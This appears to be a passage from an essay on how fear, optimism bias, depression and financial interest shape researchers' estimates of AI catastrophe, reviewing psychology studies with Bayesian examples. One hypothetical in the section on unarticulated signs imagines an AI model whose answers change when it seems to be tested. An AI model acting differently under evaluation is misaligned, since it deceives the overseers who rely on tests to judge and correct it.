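A researcher could also arrive at a low estimate gradually. Suppose she starts at 10% and reads twenty findings in a year, ten reassuring and ten alarming, each of which should shift her log-odds by 0.2. If she treats them equally, she finishes at 10%. If she gives the alarming ones only three-quarters of their proper weight, she finishes at about 6%, even though she read every finding and updated in the right direction each time.

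In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) introduced a task in which participants estimate their own chance of suffering misfortunes such as burglary, see how often each one happens to people like them, and then estimate again. Participants changed their estimates more when the news was better than they expected than when it was worse. This effect appeared in 79% of participants.

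In 2016, Shah, Harris and colleagues argued that rational people could produce this pattern. Suppose a woman thinks 40% of people like her will be burgled, but puts her own chance at 25% because her building has a guard. She then learns that the true average is 30%. The experimenters record this as bad news, because 30% is higher than her 25%. But the average is lower than she had thought, so she should lower her own estimate, to about 18% if the guard halves her odds. This correct response looks like a refusal to accept bad news. If many participants think they are safer than average, such cases can create an apparent optimism bias.

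Several studies support the original finding. Before the criticism appeared, Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that the asymmetry in people's estimates of their own risk held under different definitions of good news. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, used the critics' own approach to calculate how a dispassionate person would update. The optimism bias appeared in participants' real answers but not in the calculated ones. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, also found the asymmetry for pleasant events and argued that the critics' methods were flawed.

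In 2022, Burton and colleagues reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, where there is nothing to wish for. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) reports a failed attempt to replicate their result. Engelmann and colleagues still treat the finding as contested, and note that these studies did not experimentally vary what people had reason to want. Their own experiments varied this by making the same pattern threatening on some trials and safe on others, so they are stronger evidence that fear can bias a belief.

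Even if the asymmetry is real, it may not apply to extinction. Garrett and Sharot found that when people estimated a risk to the population instead of to themselves, their prior beliefs could account for the asymmetry. Human extinction is a risk to the population, but it is also a risk to the person making the estimate. Climate change is a closer comparison than burglary because it threatens many people at once. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025) adapted the task to 20 harmful consequences of climate change, using scientific projections as the news, and linked optimistic updating to less pro-environmental behaviour later. However, AI researchers have no agreed projection against which to correct their estimates, so they also have to judge how good or bad each piece of news is.

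### When fear makes people more vigilant

Fear can also make people pay more attention to bad news. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, gave the same kind of task to 35 people. They told 19 participants to expect to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges, and gave them difficult maths problems. The other 16 expected to write an essay that nobody would judge, and got easy problems.

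The relaxed group gave more weight to good news than to bad, as in the earlier studies. The threatened group did not, because it gave more weight to bad news than the relaxed group did and about the same weight to good news. People whose anxiety had risen most also gave the most weight to bad news.

Garrett and colleagues then tested 28 on-duty firefighters in Colorado. The more anxious firefighters showed less optimism bias, with a correlation of −0.51. The researchers did not induce anxiety this time, so the correlation does not show that anxiety reduced the bias. Both samples were small.

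The COVID-19 pandemic, a much larger threat, seems to have had a similar effect. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (2025) reports that the asymmetry faded during the pandemic and returned afterwards. However, this time it faded because people gave less weight to good news.

Fear produced wishful thinking in Engelmann's experiments but removed an optimism bias in Garrett's. Engelmann's more anxious participants also tended to show more wishful thinking, though the link was weak, while Garrett's more anxious participants showed less optimism.

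The most likely explanation is that a belief can relieve some fears but not others. A participant who fears a shock feels better if she decides that she saw the safe pattern, but wishful thinking about burglary doesn't help a participant who fears giving a speech, because she still has to give it. In the terms used earlier, Engelmann's participants felt integral anxiety and Garrett's felt incidental anxiety. If this explanation is right, a researcher who dreads AI itself is more likely to go into denial, and one who is anxious about her job is more likely to take alarming findings about AI seriously. The pandemic doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because it was both a real danger to people's health and livelihoods and a general source of stress.

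The experiments also differed in how clear the evidence was. Garrett's participants read an exact percentage, while Engelmann's saw a pattern for a fraction of a second. Engelmann's results show that vague evidence makes wishful thinking easier, which suggests that AI researchers are more at risk of denial when they judge a speculative argument than when they read a test result.

People may also respond differently when they can do something about a threat. Engelmann's participants could not prevent the shock, so they could only change how they felt about it. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether wishful thinking decreases when people can pay to avoid the harm. Some AI researchers believe their work can reduce the risk, so unlike a helpless bystander, they have a reason to look for danger.

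How long the fear lasts could matter too. Engelmann's participants waited a few seconds, and Garrett's were under threat for about an hour. Garrett and colleagues speculate that people who feel threatened for long periods could take in so much bad news that they become pessimistic. If so, someone who has worked on AI risk for years could react differently from someone hearing the argument for the first time.

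Finally, individuals differ in how prone they are to wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues compared each person's wishful thinking in one half of the trials with the other half and found a correlation of around 0.5, so it was partly a stable trait. Some participants consistently leaned towards the threatening answer. People who said they habitually expect the worst to avoid disappointment tended to show less wishful thinking, although this result was clear only after the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions difficult. Among equally frightened AI researchers, some could therefore underestimate the danger while others overestimate it.

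### What a scale of "AI pessimism aversion" can show

Psychologists have also tried to measure denial about AI with a questionnaire. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) surveyed an international sample of 543 people and defined "AI pessimism aversion" as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. Scores correlated strongly with answers to simple questions about how positive or negative people felt about AI. People who saw themselves as in control of their lives tended to feel more positive about AI, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of that link.

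The researchers had expected people who dislike risk to score lower on the scale, but found almost no relationship. This is slight evidence against the idea that the scale measures how people cope with a frightening possibility, although disliking risky choices is not the same as fearing AI.

A correlational scale can show which attitudes go together, but not why someone holds them. One person may score high because she cannot bear to think about the danger, and another because she has read the arguments and found them weak. Calling both "overly optimistic" assumes that the danger is greater than they think, which is the point in dispute. The scale also overlaps strongly with general attitudes toward AI, which suggests that it may mostly measure how much people like AI.

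An experiment could better separate denial from honest optimism. Researchers could help a random half of a group feel calmer about AI, without giving them any information about it, and then ask everyone for the probability of extinction by 2100. The calmer half should give higher numbers than the rest if dread had been pushing their estimates down, because they can better bear to face the possibility, and lower numbers if dread had been pushing them up.

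### Denial, self-image and money

A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to give a low estimate even if the thought of extinction never troubles her. She may believe the risk is 20% and say 2% in public, or she may have persuaded herself of the 2% because believing it makes her job easier to do and her company easier to defend. Her belief is biased only in the second case. Coxon claims that AI executives express fear in private. If so, some of them may be understating the risk in public without being in denial about it.

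People also deceive themselves to protect their self-image, a motive that is easy to confuse with fear. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study of people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the COVID-19 pandemic. The visitors distorted their beliefs about the risk to others more than their beliefs about the risk to themselves, which suggests that they wanted to avoid guilt more than worry. Much of Bengio's essay describes a similar motive. He was pained partly by the danger itself, but also by the thought that he had helped create it.

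These motives should lower estimates among different groups of people. Dread of extinction could affect anyone who expects to be alive when it might happen, including academics and members of the public with no stake in AI. Guilt should mainly affect people who helped build AI, and it could continue after they retire. Financial interest should most affect people with shares or salaries at risk, and weaken once they sell the shares or leave the job.

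Departures from AI companies are a poor test of this, however, since researchers who give higher estimates after resigning may have left because they had already become more worried. Career interest can also raise estimates, since someone who works for an organisation that campaigns on AI risk has a reason to give a high one. And some people with a great deal to lose still give high estimates, as Amodei and Hubinger do at Anthropic. Their estimates might be even higher if they worked elsewhere, but working at Anthropic has not brought those estimates close to zero.

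Comparing signed and anonymous answers would be a better way to detect deliberate understatement. A researcher who says 2% only to protect her company should give a higher number when nobody can trace it to her, whereas one who has convinced herself of 2% should give the same answer both times. The comparison would not show whether the second researcher had convinced herself out of dread, guilt or financial interest.

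## The view that sad people judge more accurately

Depressive realism is the claim that depressed people judge some matters more accurately than others do. Researchers have argued about it since 1979. If most people judge the future too favourably, a researcher who is too sad to reassure herself might judge it more accurately. Bengio felt good about his work during the years when he looked away from its dangers, and Garrett's threatened participants lost the optimism bias that relaxed people showed. On this view, a depressed researcher's estimate of 30% deserves more trust than a cheerful colleague's 5%, because the colleague has pleasant beliefs to protect. None of the studies below tested AI forecasters, and most asked people about a light bulb or their own lives.

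### A button and a green light

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson started the debate with *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students: Sadder but Wiser?* (1979). They ran four experiments with 288 undergraduates, half of whom scored as depressed on a symptom questionnaire. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes these students as only mildly depressed. On each trial, students chose whether to press a button, and then a green light either came on or stayed off. Afterwards, they estimated how much control they had over the light.

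Psychologists write the true degree of control as ΔP, the difference between two frequencies:

ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

Suppose she presses the button on 20 of 40 trials. If the light comes on after 15 of her presses and on 15 of the 20 trials when she doesn't press, both frequencies are 75% and she has no control. If it comes on after 15 presses but on only 5 of the trials without a press, ΔP is 75% minus 25%, so she has 50% control.

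The depressed students' estimates were close to the truth in all four experiments. The other students did equally well when the button worked and nothing was at stake. When the button did nothing, they still believed they had a fair amount of control if the light came on often or won them money. They underestimated their control when the button worked but the light cost them money.

The non-depressed students took credit for outcomes they liked and denied responsibility for those they didn't, which looks like wishful thinking. According to *Illusions of causality*, psychologists first explained the result by proposing that depressed people lack the self-serving biases that keep most people feeling well. If so, the same biases could lead a contented AI researcher to underestimate the danger of her own work.

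### Counting the pauses

Later experiments suggested that the non-depressed students may have had a good reason for their answers. In *Depressive realism and outcome density bias*, Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues (2005) varied how often the light came on and how long participants waited between trials. Depressed and non-depressed participants gave different answers only when the light came on often and the waits were long.

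During a wait, nobody can press the button and the light never comes on. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* points out that a participant who treats the wait as part of the experiment has a lot of extra evidence that no press means no light. In the example above, she had 20 trials without a press, and the light came on in 15 of them. If she also counts 40 waits, the light came on in 15 of 60 occasions without a press, or 25%. Her presses still produced a light 75% of the time, so by this count she had 50% control, and the answer that the experimenters scored as an illusion was correct.

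The depressed participants seem to have reached the right answer by ignoring part of what had happened, even if a pause shouldn't count because it is not a decision to leave the button alone. Msetfi's group interpreted the result as impaired processing of context. In a follow-up, *Depressive realism and the effect of intertrial interval on judgements*, Msetfi, Murphy and Simpson (2007) again found that non-depressed students claimed more control over an uncontrollable outcome when the gaps between trials were longer.

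Depressed people may also press the button less often. A student who presses on 36 of 40 trials sees the light follow about 27 of her presses, and has only four trials that show what happens when she doesn't press. A passive student sees the light come on many times without a press, so she would have better evidence that the button does nothing, even if she were no better at judging evidence.

The effect was also fragile. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review posted on LessWrong, describes a 1985 experiment in which Victor Benassi and Heiki Mahler repeated the button task with an observer present. This time, the depressed students gave higher estimates of their own control than the other students did.

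### The pooled evidence and a failed replication

Moore and Fresco (2012) carried out the first meta-analysis of depressive realism, covering 75 studies and 7,305 participants. They found an overall effect in its favour of d = −0.07, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, a person drawn at random from the more realistic group has only about a 52% chance of being more realistic than one drawn from the other.

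Both groups also had a positive bias, of 0.14 among depressed participants and 0.29 among the rest. The depressed participants were therefore less positive on average, but still biased.

Studies with better methods found less evidence of depressive realism. Those with an objective standard of the truth found an effect of 0.03, while those without one found 0.15. This is a problem for a claim about accuracy, because nobody can establish that a judgment is accurate without knowing the right answer. Studies that used questionnaires to identify depression were also more likely to find depressive realism than those that used structured interviews.

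In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button task with nearly 250 online workers and 134 students. They registered their plan before collecting the data, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. One group had no control over a light that came on a quarter of the time, a second had no control over a light that came on three-quarters of the time, and a third had some control.

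Neither sample showed depressive realism. Among the online workers, those with more depressive symptoms tended to overestimate their control, the opposite of the original result, though the researchers thought anxiety might explain this. Among the students, depression made little difference. Disabled World's *Depressive Realism* reports that the team also tested for overconfidence by asking people to estimate their own test scores, and that depression had no effect on it.

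In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy objected that the team had recreated only the second of her four experiments, which had produced the least robust findings. The replication therefore did not test her experiments with money at stake, which are the most relevant to wishful thinking. She also called the idea that depressed people see the world more accurately "too broad and general a statement", and said that later work had identified the conditions under which the effect occurs. Her defence makes depressive realism more plausible as a laboratory effect, but weakens it as a general reason to trust sad forecasters.

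The largest review so far fits her narrower version to some extent. Yeung, Lam and Chan (2026), in *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, combined 151 samples with 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate overall (g = 0.09, on much the same scale as d). Depressive realism was more likely when people judged their control over something, answered questions about themselves or did tasks that required complex analysis. Depressed people did worse on simple tasks, on questions that weren't about themselves and on ambiguous social information. Severe clinical depression made distortion more likely.

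Low mood could help with some parts of an AI catastrophe estimate and hinder others. The estimate requires a lot of analysis, which should favour a researcher in a low mood. Asia Research News' *A depressive mood may encourage sound judgment* gives lie detection as an example of a complex task on which such people did better. But little of the estimate concerns the researcher herself. It depends on whether rival companies will cooperate, whether governments will act and what executives really intend. She has to judge these people from ambiguous evidence, and low mood was associated with more errors in such judgments.

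Yeung's group compared existing studies with each other, so other differences between the studies could account for these patterns. They also found that studies that did not acknowledge the theory of depressive realism found distortion more often, which suggests that researchers' expectations affect the results. The overall effect is so small that choices about what to measure and report could determine whether it is positive or negative.

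### A light is not a forecast

Even a perfect replication of the button experiment would be only weak evidence about forecasting. The student whose light comes on 75% of the time whatever she does may wrongly think that her presses cause it, but she can still correctly forecast a 75% chance that it will come on after her next press. A depressed student who knows that she has no control should give the same forecast.

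The student in the button task has also watched 40 trials of what she is judging, and the experimenter can calculate the right answer. A researcher who estimates the chance of human extinction by 2100 has seen no trials. Her main difficulty is deciding which evidence is relevant, which the student doesn't have to do because the task gives her that evidence.

An illusion of control could still affect one part of an AI catastrophe estimate. Suppose a safety researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 if her field achieves nothing. If she gives the field a 60% chance of preventing it, her estimate is 8%. If pride in her work raises that 60% to 80%, her estimate falls to 4%. A depressed colleague who doesn't overrate the field's influence would avoid this error. But the experiments concerned people's control over a light a moment after they acted, which is very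 different from a research field's influence over several decades.

### Predictions of real events

Several researchers have asked depressed people to predict events and then checked what happened. In *Depression, Realism, and the Overconfidence Effect* (1991), David Dunning and Amber Story had depressed and nondepressed students predict events in their own academic and social lives and state how sure they were. In both of the paper's studies, the two groups were overconfident, meaning fewer of their predictions came true than their stated confidence implied. The depressed students were more overconfident because they were right less often.

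Dunning and Story traced the difference to two patterns. Depressed students more often predicted unusual events, which seldom happen. They were also wrong more often when they predicted that something good would happen or that something bad would not. Excessive pessimism therefore doesn't fully explain their errors, since they sometimes made predictions as optimistic as other students' but had worse outcomes.

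Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) measured the direction of error more directly in *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*. They asked 153 people with widely varying depressive symptoms to estimate the probability that each of 40 events would happen to them in the next 30 days, and later asked which had happened. People with severe symptoms were too pessimistic. People with few symptoms were slightly too optimistic, but not by a statistically significant amount. People with mild symptoms showed no systematic bias.

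The result for mild symptoms best supports the idea in this study that a little sadness helps, and Alloy and Abramson's students were also mildly depressed. However, a person can be inaccurate without being biased overall. For example, if she says 60% for events that happen 40% of the time and 40% for events that happen 60% of the time, her errors cancel. Strunk and colleagues also found that people with more symptoms made less precise predictions about undesirable events.

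*Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger recent study that found a similar pattern. Joe Maffly-Kipp, Strunk and two colleagues recruited 372 adults with either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms. The participants estimated the chance of 20 good and 20 bad everyday events in the coming month, and repeated the survey one and two months later. Highly depressed people underestimated how often good things would happen to them, while people with few symptoms overestimated it. For bad events, depressed people were less accurate, but they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate.

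The clearest bias in this study would lead a depressed researcher to underestimate the chance of good outcomes, such as AI curing diseases or making people richer. It gives less reason to think that she overestimates the chance of a bad outcome like extinction, unless she estimates that chance by asking what would have to go right to avoid it.

However, the study could have missed such a bias because its only record of what happened came from the participants. If depressed people remember bad events more readily, as theories of mood and memory predict, they would report more of them, and their high forecasts of bad events would look more accurate than they were.

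Predicting one's own life also differs from predicting the world, because the prediction can affect the outcome. A depressed person who expects nobody to invite her out may stop answering messages, making her forecast come true. Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz avoided this problem in *Depression and forecast accuracy* (2013) by asking people for probabilities about the 2010 football World Cup, which no participant could influence. The more depressed forecasters were less accurate in two rounds of predictions, on several measures.

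The main reason was that they neglected base rates, the frequencies with which such outcomes normally occur. Their probabilities were further from the base rates, especially for unlikely outcomes. If an outcome has a base rate of 3%, a forecast that misses it by more than three percentage points must be too high. Many people would consider extinction from AI in the next ten years unlikely, so this is probably the most relevant finding here for AI forecasters. However, it may not carry over to AI, because football tournaments have a long history from which to take base rates and extinction from AI has none.

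The evidence on forecasts of outside events is mixed. In *The Up Side of Being Down*, Jannati, Khalaf and Nguyen found that crowdsourced forecasts of company earnings were more accurate when depression rates in the US population were higher, though they did not measure the forecasters' moods.

Anxiety may matter more than depression among people who worry about AI. In *Depression, Generalized Anxiety Disorder, and Certainty in Pessimistic Predictions about the Future* (2007), 65 undergraduates filled in questionnaires about both and predicted whether various events would happen to them. Those with more symptoms of either condition expected more bad events. The study compared symptoms with expectations, so it doesn't show whether the anxious students' predictions were wrong.

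### How depressed people take in news

Experiments on belief updating are better evidence for the view that sad people judge more accurately. Healthy people tend to revise their estimates of personal misfortune more after good news than after bad. Christoph Korn and colleagues first reported that people with major depression lack this asymmetry.

*Losing the rose tinted glasses* (Garrett, Sharot and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with 15 unmedicated depressed patients and 14 healthy people. Each participant judged 80 misfortunes. Of the healthy participants, 93% changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, compared with 60% of the patients. The patients responded about as much as the healthy group to good news, but more to bad news. Only three of the patients were severely depressed, so the result applies mainly to mild and moderate cases.

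*Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent replication, with 54 people reporting fairly severe depression and 56 healthy people. The table gives their average results for negative events, in percentage points. The last column is the share of the gap between the first estimate and the true average that participants closed.

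| Group | News | Gap before the news | Movement | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Good | 24 | 12.5 | 52% |
| Healthy | Bad | 22 | 8.0 | 36% |
| Depressed | Good | 29 | 10.5 | 38% |
| Depressed | Bad | 21 | 11.3 | 54% |

Depressed participants changed their estimates by about the same amount after good and bad news, which researchers have described as unbiased. But their initial estimates were further from the truth when the news was good, so they closed a much smaller share of the gap after good news than after bad. On this measure, they were about as biased as the healthy group, but in the opposite direction.

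It is hard to say which measure is right, because the average risk for similar people may differ from a participant's own risk. The depressed participants were younger and less likely to have a job, so a high estimate may have been reasonable for some of them.

The healthy participants revised their estimates for positive events as much after good news as after bad news, so Hobbs and colleagues called their evidence on these events inconclusive.

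Other evidence suggests that depressed people mainly have trouble updating their beliefs in response to good news. *Belief Updating Deficits in Depression*, a meta-analysis of 33 papers with 3,431 people, found that those with more symptoms updated slightly less in response to positive information. The correlation was −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. The meta-analysis found no link for negative information, which conflicts with the stronger response to bad news in Garrett and Sharot's small sample.

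Tobias Kube and colleagues suggest that depressed people protect their negative expectations by treating a success as a special case, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Depression May Cause Us to View Success as an Exception*. A researcher might do this when a safety test goes well by deciding that the test was too easy, though sometimes she would be right.

Beliefs can also change back after the experimenters stop measuring. Maffly-Kipp's depressed participants became more hopeful after good events more readily than the others did, but by the third month many had reversed the change. Their revised expectations about bad events were much more likely to last.

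Over a year, this could matter more than the first reaction to each piece of news. The researcher from the previous section starts at 10% and reads ten reassuring and ten alarming findings, each of which shifts her estimate by 0.2 in log-odds. If half the effect of the reassuring findings fades, she ends the year at about 23% instead of 10%, even though she responded correctly to every finding when she read it.

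### When a gloomy lean looks like accuracy

A person who always leans towards predicting bad outcomes will look perceptive wherever such outcomes are common. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the projects they are judging. The gloomy one gives every project a 60% chance of failing, and the cheerful one gives every project a 40% chance. They judge 100 projects in an industry where 70 fail, and 100 in another where 20 fail.

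One way to score them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower is better. If a forecaster always gives the probability f and a fraction b of the projects fail, the score is:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (f − b)²

The first part is the same for both forecasters, so the gap between f and b decides who wins.

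| Industry | Gloomy forecaster (60%) | Cheerful forecaster (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 projects fail | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 20 of 100 projects fail | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The gloomy forecaster is more accurate than the other in the first industry and less accurate in the second, although neither has examined any of the projects. A skilled forecaster would give higher probabilities of failure to the projects that went on to fail, and could do well in both industries.

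Something similar happened in the experiment by Hobbs and colleagues. Their results imply that the true average was about 31% for the bad events and about 24% for the good ones. Healthy participants initially estimated 36% for bad events and 41% for good ones, while depressed participants estimated 45% and 33%. The depressed group was therefore further from the truth on bad events and closer to it on good ones. A psychologist who had asked about only one kind of event could have reported either depressive realism or distortion, depending on which kind it was.

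The button task has the same weakness in its best-known condition. Participants had no control, so the lowest possible answer was correct, and anyone inclined to give low answers would have seemed accurate. That inclination can't explain everything Alloy and Abramson found, because their depressed students also judged correctly when the button worked.

Nobody knows how common bad outcomes are at each step of the argument for AI catastrophe. They may be common at some steps and rare at others. A researcher who expects every safeguard to have holes could often be right, because testers keep finding them. The same pessimism could badly mislead her about whether a system that got past its safeguards would go on to kill everyone, and her record on safeguards would not reveal the error.

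## The view that fear of AI is itself evidence

The gloomy forecaster in the last example gave every project the same chance of failing, so her gloom was no evidence about any of them. By contrast, a researcher might have felt calm about chess programs and image generators but be frightened by the newest models. Her reaction differs between systems and may depend on how dangerous they are.

On this view, readers should not discount an estimate just because the forecaster is afraid. She may be responding to real signs of danger, including some that she can't yet put into an argument. The claim covers only integral fear, which comes from thinking about AI itself, because worries about other things, such as a mortgage, are not evidence about extinction. The case for this view rests on philosophy and on studies of people predicting elections, films and the weather. None of the studies below tested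 AI forecasters.

### Calm can be a mistake too

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Feeling Rational*, argued that a feeling is as reasonable as the thinking behind it. If a hot iron approaches someone's face and she believes it is cool, her calm is mistaken because her belief is. He therefore treats calm as an emotional state like any other, not as the default. A reader who asks whether fear raised one researcher's estimate of catastrophe to 30% should also ask whether calm lowered a colleague's to 1%.

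The same essay limits how a person can use her own fear as evidence. Yudkowsky imagines someone who believes that a goblin in his closet ties his shoelaces together. He may or may not be angry about it, but anger should not change what he expects to find when he opens the closet. Likewise, a researcher who has concluded that extinction has a 30% chance may reasonably be terrified, but because her terror came from that estimate, it gives her no reason to raise the estimate to 40%.

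In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that strong emotions can be appropriate, but thought people were right to expect more bias where emotions are stronger. Another commenter objected that nobody can form a picture of the world without emotion. Yudkowsky replied that the role emotions play in motivating people should not affect belief, but that emotions may also have a role in perceiving what is true. The case for treating fear as evidence depends on this second role.

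Fear can also be useful without being accurate. *Rational feelings*, another LessWrong post, points out that a feeling in itself is neither rational nor irrational, and that people who ask whether one is rational may mean it as a behaviour or as a statement. A researcher's fear might be good for her as a behaviour, because it gets her to work on safety, and still be false as a statement that AI is likely to kill everyone.

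### Signs that a person cannot put into words

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make decisions, described a lieutenant whose crew was hosing what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond to the water as he expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He felt uneasy without knowing why and ordered everyone out. The floor soon collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. An observer who discounted the lieutenant's unease because he couldn't give an argument for it would have made a fatal error.

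Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied something similar. Participants drew cards from four decks, two of which paid larger wins but lost money in the long run. Healthy participants began to sweat before drawing from the bad decks, and started to avoid them, before they could explain what was wrong. Patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion kept choosing the bad decks. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later found that healthy participants usually knew more about the decks than the original experiment had detected, so their feelings may not have preceded their knowledge by as much as it first seemed.

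A safety researcher who has read thousands of transcripts of AI models at work could be in the lieutenant's position. She might notice that a new model's answers change slightly when it seems to be being tested, and feel alarmed weeks before she can show a pattern. If she waits for an argument before adjusting her estimate, she ignores something she has observed.

### Whether fear is a kind of perception

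The philosophers Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring generalize this idea by likening emotions to perceptions. A person who sees a tree as green can reasonably believe that it is green unless she has some reason to distrust her eyes. When she is afraid of a dog, it seems dangerous to her, and on their account her fear can support the belief that it is dangerous in much the same way.

Comparing fear to perception explains why people stay afraid of things they know to be harmless. Someone standing on a glass floor high above a street can be sure that it will hold and still be afraid. If her fear were simply a judgment that the floor is dangerous, she would be contradicting herself. On the perceptual account, her fear is like an optical illusion in which one of two equal lines still looks longer after she has measured both.

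Michael Brady, in *Emotional Insight* (2013), replies that an emotion prompts a search for reasons but does not supply one. A person asked why she believes a tree is green can answer that it looks green, but if she is asked why she believes a dog is dangerous, "because I'm afraid of it" is a poor answer, and she has to mention its teeth or its growl. Brady thinks fear is valuable because it holds her attention on the dog until she finds out whether such reasons exist.

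On Brady's account, a researcher's fear of AI gives her good reason to look for evidence of danger, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence she finds. If she searches for a year and finds none, she should begin to distrust the fear.

The lieutenant is a hard case for Brady because the lieutenant had no time to search and was right to act. But people trust his unease because firefighters have seen many fires and learned how each one turned out. Someone without that experience who had the same feeling would deserve less trust. Whether or not fear resembles perception, it supports a belief only to the extent that it reliably occurs when there is danger and not when there isn't.

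### A danger can be unacceptable at 1%

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at TU Delft, has spent years defending public emotion about nuclear power, cloning and other technologies. In *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she criticises policymakers who dismiss the public's fears and rely on experts' calculations. She also criticises those who simply give in to the fears, as she thinks Germany did when it decided, without any public debate, to end its nuclear programme after the 2011 Fukushima accident. She wants people to discuss the emotions and the concerns behind them openly.

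In her view, those concerns are often sound. Sympathy can make people notice that a technology harms one group and benefits another. Indignation can alert them that someone has imposed a risk on them without asking. Fear can point to harmful consequences that nobody has foreseen. The experts who develop a technology may feel this fear too.

Most of these insights concern whether a risk is acceptable, not how probable it is. Suppose a company's work carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and the company never asked anyone's permission. A researcher may be right to be outraged by that, but if her outrage leads her to put the risk at 10%, her forecast is wrong. Only Roeser's point about unforeseen consequences bears directly on the probability, because someone who suspects that the experts have missed something has a reason to think their estimate is too low.

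In the talk *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Roeser (2021) conceded that emotions can cloud people's understanding of quantitative information about risks, but argued that they help with ethical questions such as fairness, responsibility and which tasks people should hand over to machines.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries more that fear clouds judgment. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he describes "probability neglect", in which people who feel strongly about a bad outcome focus on how bad it is and lose sight of how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated this by asking people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10, less than one and a half times as much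 money to avoid a chance 99 times as large.

Roeser (2019) answered that science and statistics should inform people's emotions about risk, but that decisions that ignore moral emotions suffer from "complexity neglect". This is a good reply about policy, but Sunstein's point about forecasts still holds. If a person would be almost as frightened by a 1% chance of extinction as by a 50% chance, their fear is very weak evidence about the probability.

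### When someone else's fear should change an estimate

Another person's fear is evidence of danger if she is more likely to be afraid when the danger is real than when it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(afraid | danger is real) / P(afraid | danger is not real)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the arguments for an AI catastrophe by 2100 are sound, and assumes that the catastrophe will happen only if they are. An expert has an 80% chance of being frightened if the arguments are sound and a 60% chance if they are not, because an unsound argument about extinction can still be frightening. When the reader learns that she is afraid, he multiplies his odds of 1 to 9 by 80/60, or 1.33, which raises his estimate that the arguments are sound from 10% to about 13%.

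He would have learned more if she had been calm. Sound arguments leave her calm 20% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time, so her calm would have halved his odds and lowered his estimate to about 5%. Anyone who counts an expert's fear as evidence for catastrophe also has to count the expert's calm as evidence against it.

| Afraid if danger is real | Afraid if it is not | Reader's estimate if she is afraid | Reader's estimate if she is calm |
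|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The expert in the third row is afraid of almost everything, so her fear is weak evidence of danger, but it would be informative if something didn't frighten her. In the last row, her fear is unrelated to whether the danger is real, so it isn't evidence either way.

How the reader heard about the fear also matters. If a journalist interviews twenty experts like the one in the second row and reports only on a frightened one, the reader learns almost nothing, since at least one of the twenty would almost certainly be afraid in either case. The reader would need to know how many were afraid. Palisade's interviewees raise the same problem, since most of them had something they wanted to say.

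The probabilities must also be conditional on what the reader already knows. Suppose he has read the same arguments as the expert, judged them as well as she can, and arrived at 10%. Suppose also that her fear is a reaction only to those arguments. Given the arguments, she is equally likely to be afraid whether or not the danger is real, so the ratio is 1 and his estimate should stay at 10%. If he raised it to 13%, he would be counting the arguments twice, once in his own judgment and again through her fear.

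The error from double counting grows quickly with the number of experts. If ten experts like her had each become afraid after studying separate evidence, the reader could multiply his odds by 1.33 ten times, which would raise his estimate from 10% to about 66%. If one essay frightened all ten and they tend to react alike, their combined fear is little more evidence than one expert's fear, and his estimate should rise only to about 13%. If he has already judged the essay as well as they have, their fear should not change his estimate.

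An expert's fear can still be informative. She may have seen test results that her employer hasn't published. She may also be better than the reader at checking a technical premise, in which case her fear suggests that a competent person looked for a flaw and didn't find one. But if she has given a probability, it usually conveys the same information more precisely, and a reader who adjusts his estimate for both her probability and her fear has counted one belief twice. Her fear is most informative when it doesn't match her stated probability, as may be true of the executives who, according to Coxon, express fear in private.

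### People who trust their feelings

In *Feeling the Future*, Pham, Lee and Stephen (2012) reported the best-known evidence that feelings can improve forecasts. In eight studies with more than 1,250 people, they found that participants who trusted their feelings predicted events better than those who didn't. They called this the "emotional oracle effect".

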